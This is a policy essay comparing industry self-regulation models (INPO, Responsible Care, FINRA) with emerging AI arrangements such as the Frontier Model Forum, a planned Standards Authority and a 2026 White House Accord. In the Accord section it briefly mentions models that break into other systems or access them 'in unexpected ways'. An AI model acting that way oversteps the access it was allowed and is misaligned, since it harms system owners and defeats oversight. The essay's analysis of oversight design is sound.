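Congress has set no limit on the pace of AI, so developers that want common rules must write and run their own, usually through a joint body or a signed pact. Five features largely determine what the body or pact can achieve: who pays, who may join, who checks on members, what happens to members that break the rules, and what outside force backs the rules. Nuclear operators, chemical makers and stockbrokers made very different choices about these features, and AI developers can learn from each industry's decades of experience.

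### INPO: nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of it *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Federal law also gave the companies a financial stake in one another's safety. If an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every American operator has to contribute, up to a limit that now exceeds $150 million for each reactor it runs. AI developers have no comparable duty to pay for one another's accidents.

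INPO's members fund it through dues, and by 2010 its budget was about $100 million a year. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of about twenty people, including engineers on loan from other plants. The team watches operators at work, interviews staff and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The visiting engineers know from their own plants where people cut corners, and they can copy anything the host plant does better.

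INPO can't fine a company or close a plant, so it relies on pressure from peers, an insurer and the government. At a closed yearly meeting, its president showed the chief executives every company's rating by name. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can shut a reactor down.

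The NRC's power was decisive at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's managers for years, but they changed little. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the company needed permission to restart the plant. INPO told the company that its recovery plan was inadequate, and early in 1988 the chairman and the president left.

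Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, and operators also had a commercial motive, since a plant that rarely shuts down sells more electricity. INPO and the NRC still missed some dangers. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, after years of corrosion that neither body had caught.

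INPO keeps its reports confidential so that operators will speak frankly. It shared some with the NRC on condition that the agency not publish them. A public-interest group asked for copies in 1984, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. A similar rule would ease the disclosure dilemma for AI developers, but the public would have to trust ratings it couldn't see.

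INPO also had an advantage that a similar body for AI would lack. In its early years, most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regions at prices that regulators controlled, so a company lost no customers by teaching its methods to another. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill noted this difference when it considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, where companies compete and guard their technology. It still recommended that the oil industry set up its own safety institute.

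### Responsible Care: a code without sanctions

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's trade association later created Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and transport. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) dates the programme to 1989 and explains it as a response to the industry's poor public image. The policy researcher Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people consider unsafe or untrustworthy.

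The association required every member to adopt the codes, but companies graded their own progress and did not need outside confirmation of the grades. Throughout the 1990s, the association expelled no members for falling short.

Lenox warns of adverse selection and moral hazard in programmes like this, as well as free-riding. Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a clean company and 20 to a dirty one, which has more criticism to deflect. If dues and paperwork cost either company 12, only the dirty one joins, which is adverse selection. Following the code would cost it another 5, but nobody checks, so it ignores the code, which is moral hazard. If inspectors could have it expelled, it would follow the code, because it would still gain 3 by staying. If following the code cost 10 instead of 5, it would leave.

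King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether Responsible Care made its members cleaner. They used data for 1987 to 1996 from the US government's Toxics Release Inventory, to which large plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, since some do far more harm per kilogram than others. They then compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size and line of business would normally emit. Finally, they combined the results for each company's plants and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

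Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will join for the reputation without doing the work.

Their comparison of members with non-members would miss any improvement that Responsible Care prompted among non-members. Emissions data are also a poor measure of the risk of another Bhopal, the programme's original concern. But later research that compared similar plants didn't find that membership reduced pollution either, so it is hard to call the early programme a success on that measure.

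The association eventually required outside certification of its members' management systems. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly influenced the programme's reform. He adds that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

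### FINRA: a private regulator with legal powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Its members fund it, as INPO's do, but it has legal powers that INPO lacks. A firm that sells securities to the public practically has to belong, so expulsion can put it out of business. FINRA inspects members' records and can fine or suspend firms that break its rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves those rules, hears appeals and can punish FINRA itself.

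Investment firms policed themselves under a New Deal law until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1935. The voluntary body that followed couldn't discipline firms that stayed outside it, so in 1938 Congress authorised associations of brokers with legal powers. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered the next year. William Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, wanted the industry to do most of the regulating while the government held its own powers in reserve.

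In the 1990s the SEC had to discipline the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry's self-regulatory body. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks on Nasdaq, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at their customers' expense. The NASD was supposed to police these dealers, but they had great influence over it. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD and required it to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. A joint body of AI developers could similarly overlook a practice that suited its largest members. If the body had no supervisor, outsiders such as competition authorities would have to notice and intervene.

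According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the SEC once held its power in reserve but now increasingly determines FINRA's rules and reviews its decisions. The institute considers some of this oversight justified, because expulsion from FINRA may shut a firm out of the securities industry. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could keep developers out of the market would probably need similar government review, so it couldn't be entirely private.

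### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members fund the nonprofit, which admits only companies that build frontier models and show a commitment to safety. It publishes advice on testing and safeguards. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It doesn't inspect its members or fine those that withhold information.

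In October 2023 the four founders and several philanthropists also announced an AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for outside researchers. It has paid for work on biological and cyber risks, among other things, which is research that invites free-riding. But the fund is small relative to the industry behind it. In September 2026 OpenAI alone was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, about 3,000 times the fund's initial size (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). INPO spends more every few weeks than the fund had at the start.

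The lack of sanctions matters less for the forum than it did for Responsible Care. A developer gains little by hiding a security flaw that could hurt everyone, and if the others find it unhelpful, they may not share their warnings with it. The forum's design therefore suits the exchange of safety findings, but it would not suit a limit on the pace of development, where a developer could gain a large and lasting advantage by breaking the agreement.

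### The planned Standards Authority

Demis Hassabis proposed a stronger body on 14 July 2026. Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the US government's standards institute, and Duffy describe his plan for an American-led Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. The new body would test the most powerful systems before release. Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of its funding, because it would need top technical staff and a lot of computing power (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

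Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would supervise the body. According to Fortune, no other federal agency has a clear legal mandate to hand powers to self-regulators and oversee how they use them.

The plan for federal oversight then stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to continue without the government, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that their planned body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. In late September the companies were considering candidates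 for chief executive and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had not announced what it could do to a member that broke its rules.

Without compulsory membership or a government supervisor, the Standards Authority would look like FINRA but have power closer to that of Responsible Care. A broker that FINRA expels can hardly stay in business, but a developer expelled by the Standards Authority could keep selling its models and would no longer have to follow the Authority's rules. If safety depends on the least careful developer, expulsion might make everyone less safe.

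Developers would have a stronger reason to remain members if customers or insurers required it. Suppose following the rules costs a developer 50 a year, and leaving would cost it only 10 in lost goodwill, so it leaves. If governments and large companies bought only from members, and their business was worth 60 a year to the developer, leaving would cost it 70 and it would stay. The buyers would have to decide to require membership themselves, because an agreement among developers to shut out a rival could break competition law.

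Smaller companies worry about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Nasdaq case gives this suspicion some support. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that a government supervisor should approve a self-regulatory body's budget, set the rules for open-weight models, and decide which developers have to join. The supervisor should also be able to reject the body's rules and punish the body.

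Lawfare also finds drawbacks in every candidate for supervisor. The SEC knows how to oversee self-regulators but lacks the expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. A new agency would avoid these problems but would be the hardest to get through Congress and could take years to set up. The developers can launch a private body much sooner. They could design it so that a supervisor could take over later, for example by keeping test records in a form an agency could inspect.

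### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). In the text, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length, each company promises four layers of control:

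1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of independent directors oversees the process and receives reports from the others.

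Banks have a similar structure, with internal controls, a separate risk department and auditors. But they also have government supervisors who can read the findings and order changes, and the accord doesn't provide for such a supervisor.

The accord is a set of separate promises, since it creates no organisation with its own staff or common standards. Each company designs its own controls, reports to its own board and, like the polluting plants in Gujarat, picks its own auditor. Two companies could therefore both keep their promises while testing for different things.

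Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission may have the most useful power here, because it has long treated broken public promises, such as those in privacy policies, as deception of customers. A company that falsely told its customers it had an outside auditor could be breaking the law even though the accord is voluntary. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, but the White House has not announced that he will use this power.

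The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
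| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Put minimum standards for those controls into effect | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to review compliance | End of January 2027 |

Outsiders can easily check some of these steps, such as whether a company has named an auditor by New Year. Judging the quality of the work will be harder. The auditors may start a month before the minimum standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing. The White House also wants the controls to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That would address the kind of failure behind the attack on Hugging Face. But the accord doesn't limit the speed of development, and in Gan's model better safety work alone does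 little to slow a race.

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, require even less. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland in September. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* counts ten principles and lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The principles include human accountability and "prudence at the frontier". They are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

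### The arrangements compared

| | Who pays | Who may join | Who checks | What happens to violators | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **INPO** | Members | Nuclear operators, all of which belong | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | Poor ratings in front of peers, higher premiums | The NRC can close plants |
| **Responsible Care in the 1990s** | Members | Compulsory for members of the trade association | Each company graded itself | Expulsion was possible, but nobody suffered it | Public distrust and the threat of new laws |
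| **FINRA** | Members | Practically compulsory for brokers | FINRA's examiners | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | The SEC can overrule or punish FINRA |
| **Frontier Model Forum** | Members, with donors helping to pay for research | Frontier developers that meet its criteria | No inspectors | No fines | No supervisor |
| **Standards Authority (planned)** | Probably industry | Undecided | Probably the auditors it certifies | Undecided | No supervisor planned |
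| **White House Accord** | Each company pays for its own controls | Six companies have signed | Each company's own team, outside auditor and directors | No set penalty | Pressure from the White House, and perhaps future laws |

All six bodies receive industry money, so that can't explain why some work better than others. INPO and FINRA have inspectors who don't work for the company they inspect, and in both industries a company that ignores the rules can lose its right to operate. Responsible Care had neither in the 1990s. Three older cases can't show which of these features matters most. But inspections alone weren't enough at Peach Bottom, which suggests an AI body with excellent auditors could still struggle to change a stubborn developer.

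### Does self-regulation prepare for law or delay it?

Supporters of self-regulation argue that it builds skills and institutions that the law can use later. A joint body can train auditors, develop tests and collect incident reports while legislators debate. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues for federally backed self-regulators because Congress is slow and recent Supreme Court rulings have weakened federal agencies. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Juan Londono, October 2026) calls the White House Accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will work only with binding enforcement or federal oversight.

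Critics fear that a voluntary body removes the pressure for a law. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord "a start". But Basu reports that David Sacks treated it as if the work were done, and Duball calls it a temporary substitute for legislation that Trump still opposes.

Both sides can be right, depending on how likely a law is. Suppose a law would reduce a risk by 80% and cost each company 30. A self-regulator strict enough to make legislators drop the law would reduce the risk by 60% and cost each company 12. If the companies do nothing, the law passes with probability *p*, so each company's expected cost is 30*p*.

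| Chance of a law if companies do nothing | What companies do | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | Nothing, because 30*p* is less than 12 | The public can only hope for a law |
| 40% to 75% | Regulate themselves | The public gains, because a certain 60% is better than 80% times *p* |
| Above 75% | Regulate themselves | The public loses, because a law would probably have passed and achieved more |

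Economists have reached similar conclusions with fuller models. In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005), Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty found that a self-regulator investigates its members less often than customers would choose. When the government threatens to step in, the self-regulator investigates just enough to prevent it. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett were more optimistic in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies that avert a law by restraining themselves usually leave the public better off, because this avoids the cost of campaigning for the law. They also found that American companies cut toxic emissions more where environmental groups had gained members, which suggests that companies respond to the threat of regulation.

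INPO delayed a binding rule on training nuclear workers, but it also prepared plants to comply with one. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set training requirements. The NRC relied on INPO's training programme instead of writing a binding rule, until a federal court ruled in 1990 that this wasn't enough. Plants already knew how to comply with the rule the NRC adopted in 1993, because it required much the same approach to training that INPO had spread through the industry.

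Responsible Care delayed the law less. Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out that the programme had much in common with a 1990 addition to the Clean Air Act that requires companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how accidents could happen and write a plan to prevent them. The industry developed the programme at around the same time as Congress debated the law, so it may have been anticipating the new rules as much as inspiring them. The law also reached companies outside the association, and the government could enforce it. The brokers' self-regulator became effective only after Congress had given it legal powers, which is less encouraging for voluntary bodies.

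These cases support the idea that self-regulation can prepare for law, provided an outside authority can punish companies in the meantime. They give little support to the idea that a voluntary code can replace such an authority. All three industries ended up with binding rules, so the cases also don't support the fear that self-regulation permanently prevents laws. But a delay of eleven years, or even two, is much more serious in AI, where the technology changes within months. The nuclear, chemical and brokerage industries each tightened their rules after a disaster that most people survived. Another Lawfare article argues that if AI developers' own warnings are correct, some harms will be irreversible, so regulators have to act before models reach the public.

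In AI, too, a voluntary practice has become law. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, other developers followed, and in 2025 California made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. The state could do this quickly because companies had already shown that they could write the frameworks. But the law leaves companies room to write them vaguely, as critics of self-regulation would have predicted.

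The threat of a stronger federal law looks weak. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) called the chances of any AI bill passing by the end of the year slim. In the example above, companies that expected the threat to stay weak would do little, though they might still restrain themselves for fear of lawsuits, state laws or foreign governments. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by a British House of Commons committee, says Britain lacks, among other things, legal powers to examine models, independent checks on safety claims and a power to stop dangerous development.

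Governments could also make private regulation compulsory. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose requiring companies to buy regulatory services from a private regulator licensed by the government. The government would set the results regulators had to achieve and let them choose the methods, which would combine private expertise with legal force. But developers would prefer the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to withdraw the licences of regulators that let standards slip. This is feasible when failures are common, because they soon appear in the data. With rare catastrophes, however, a careless regulator could have a perfect record until one happened, so the government would have to inspect regulators' work as well as their results.
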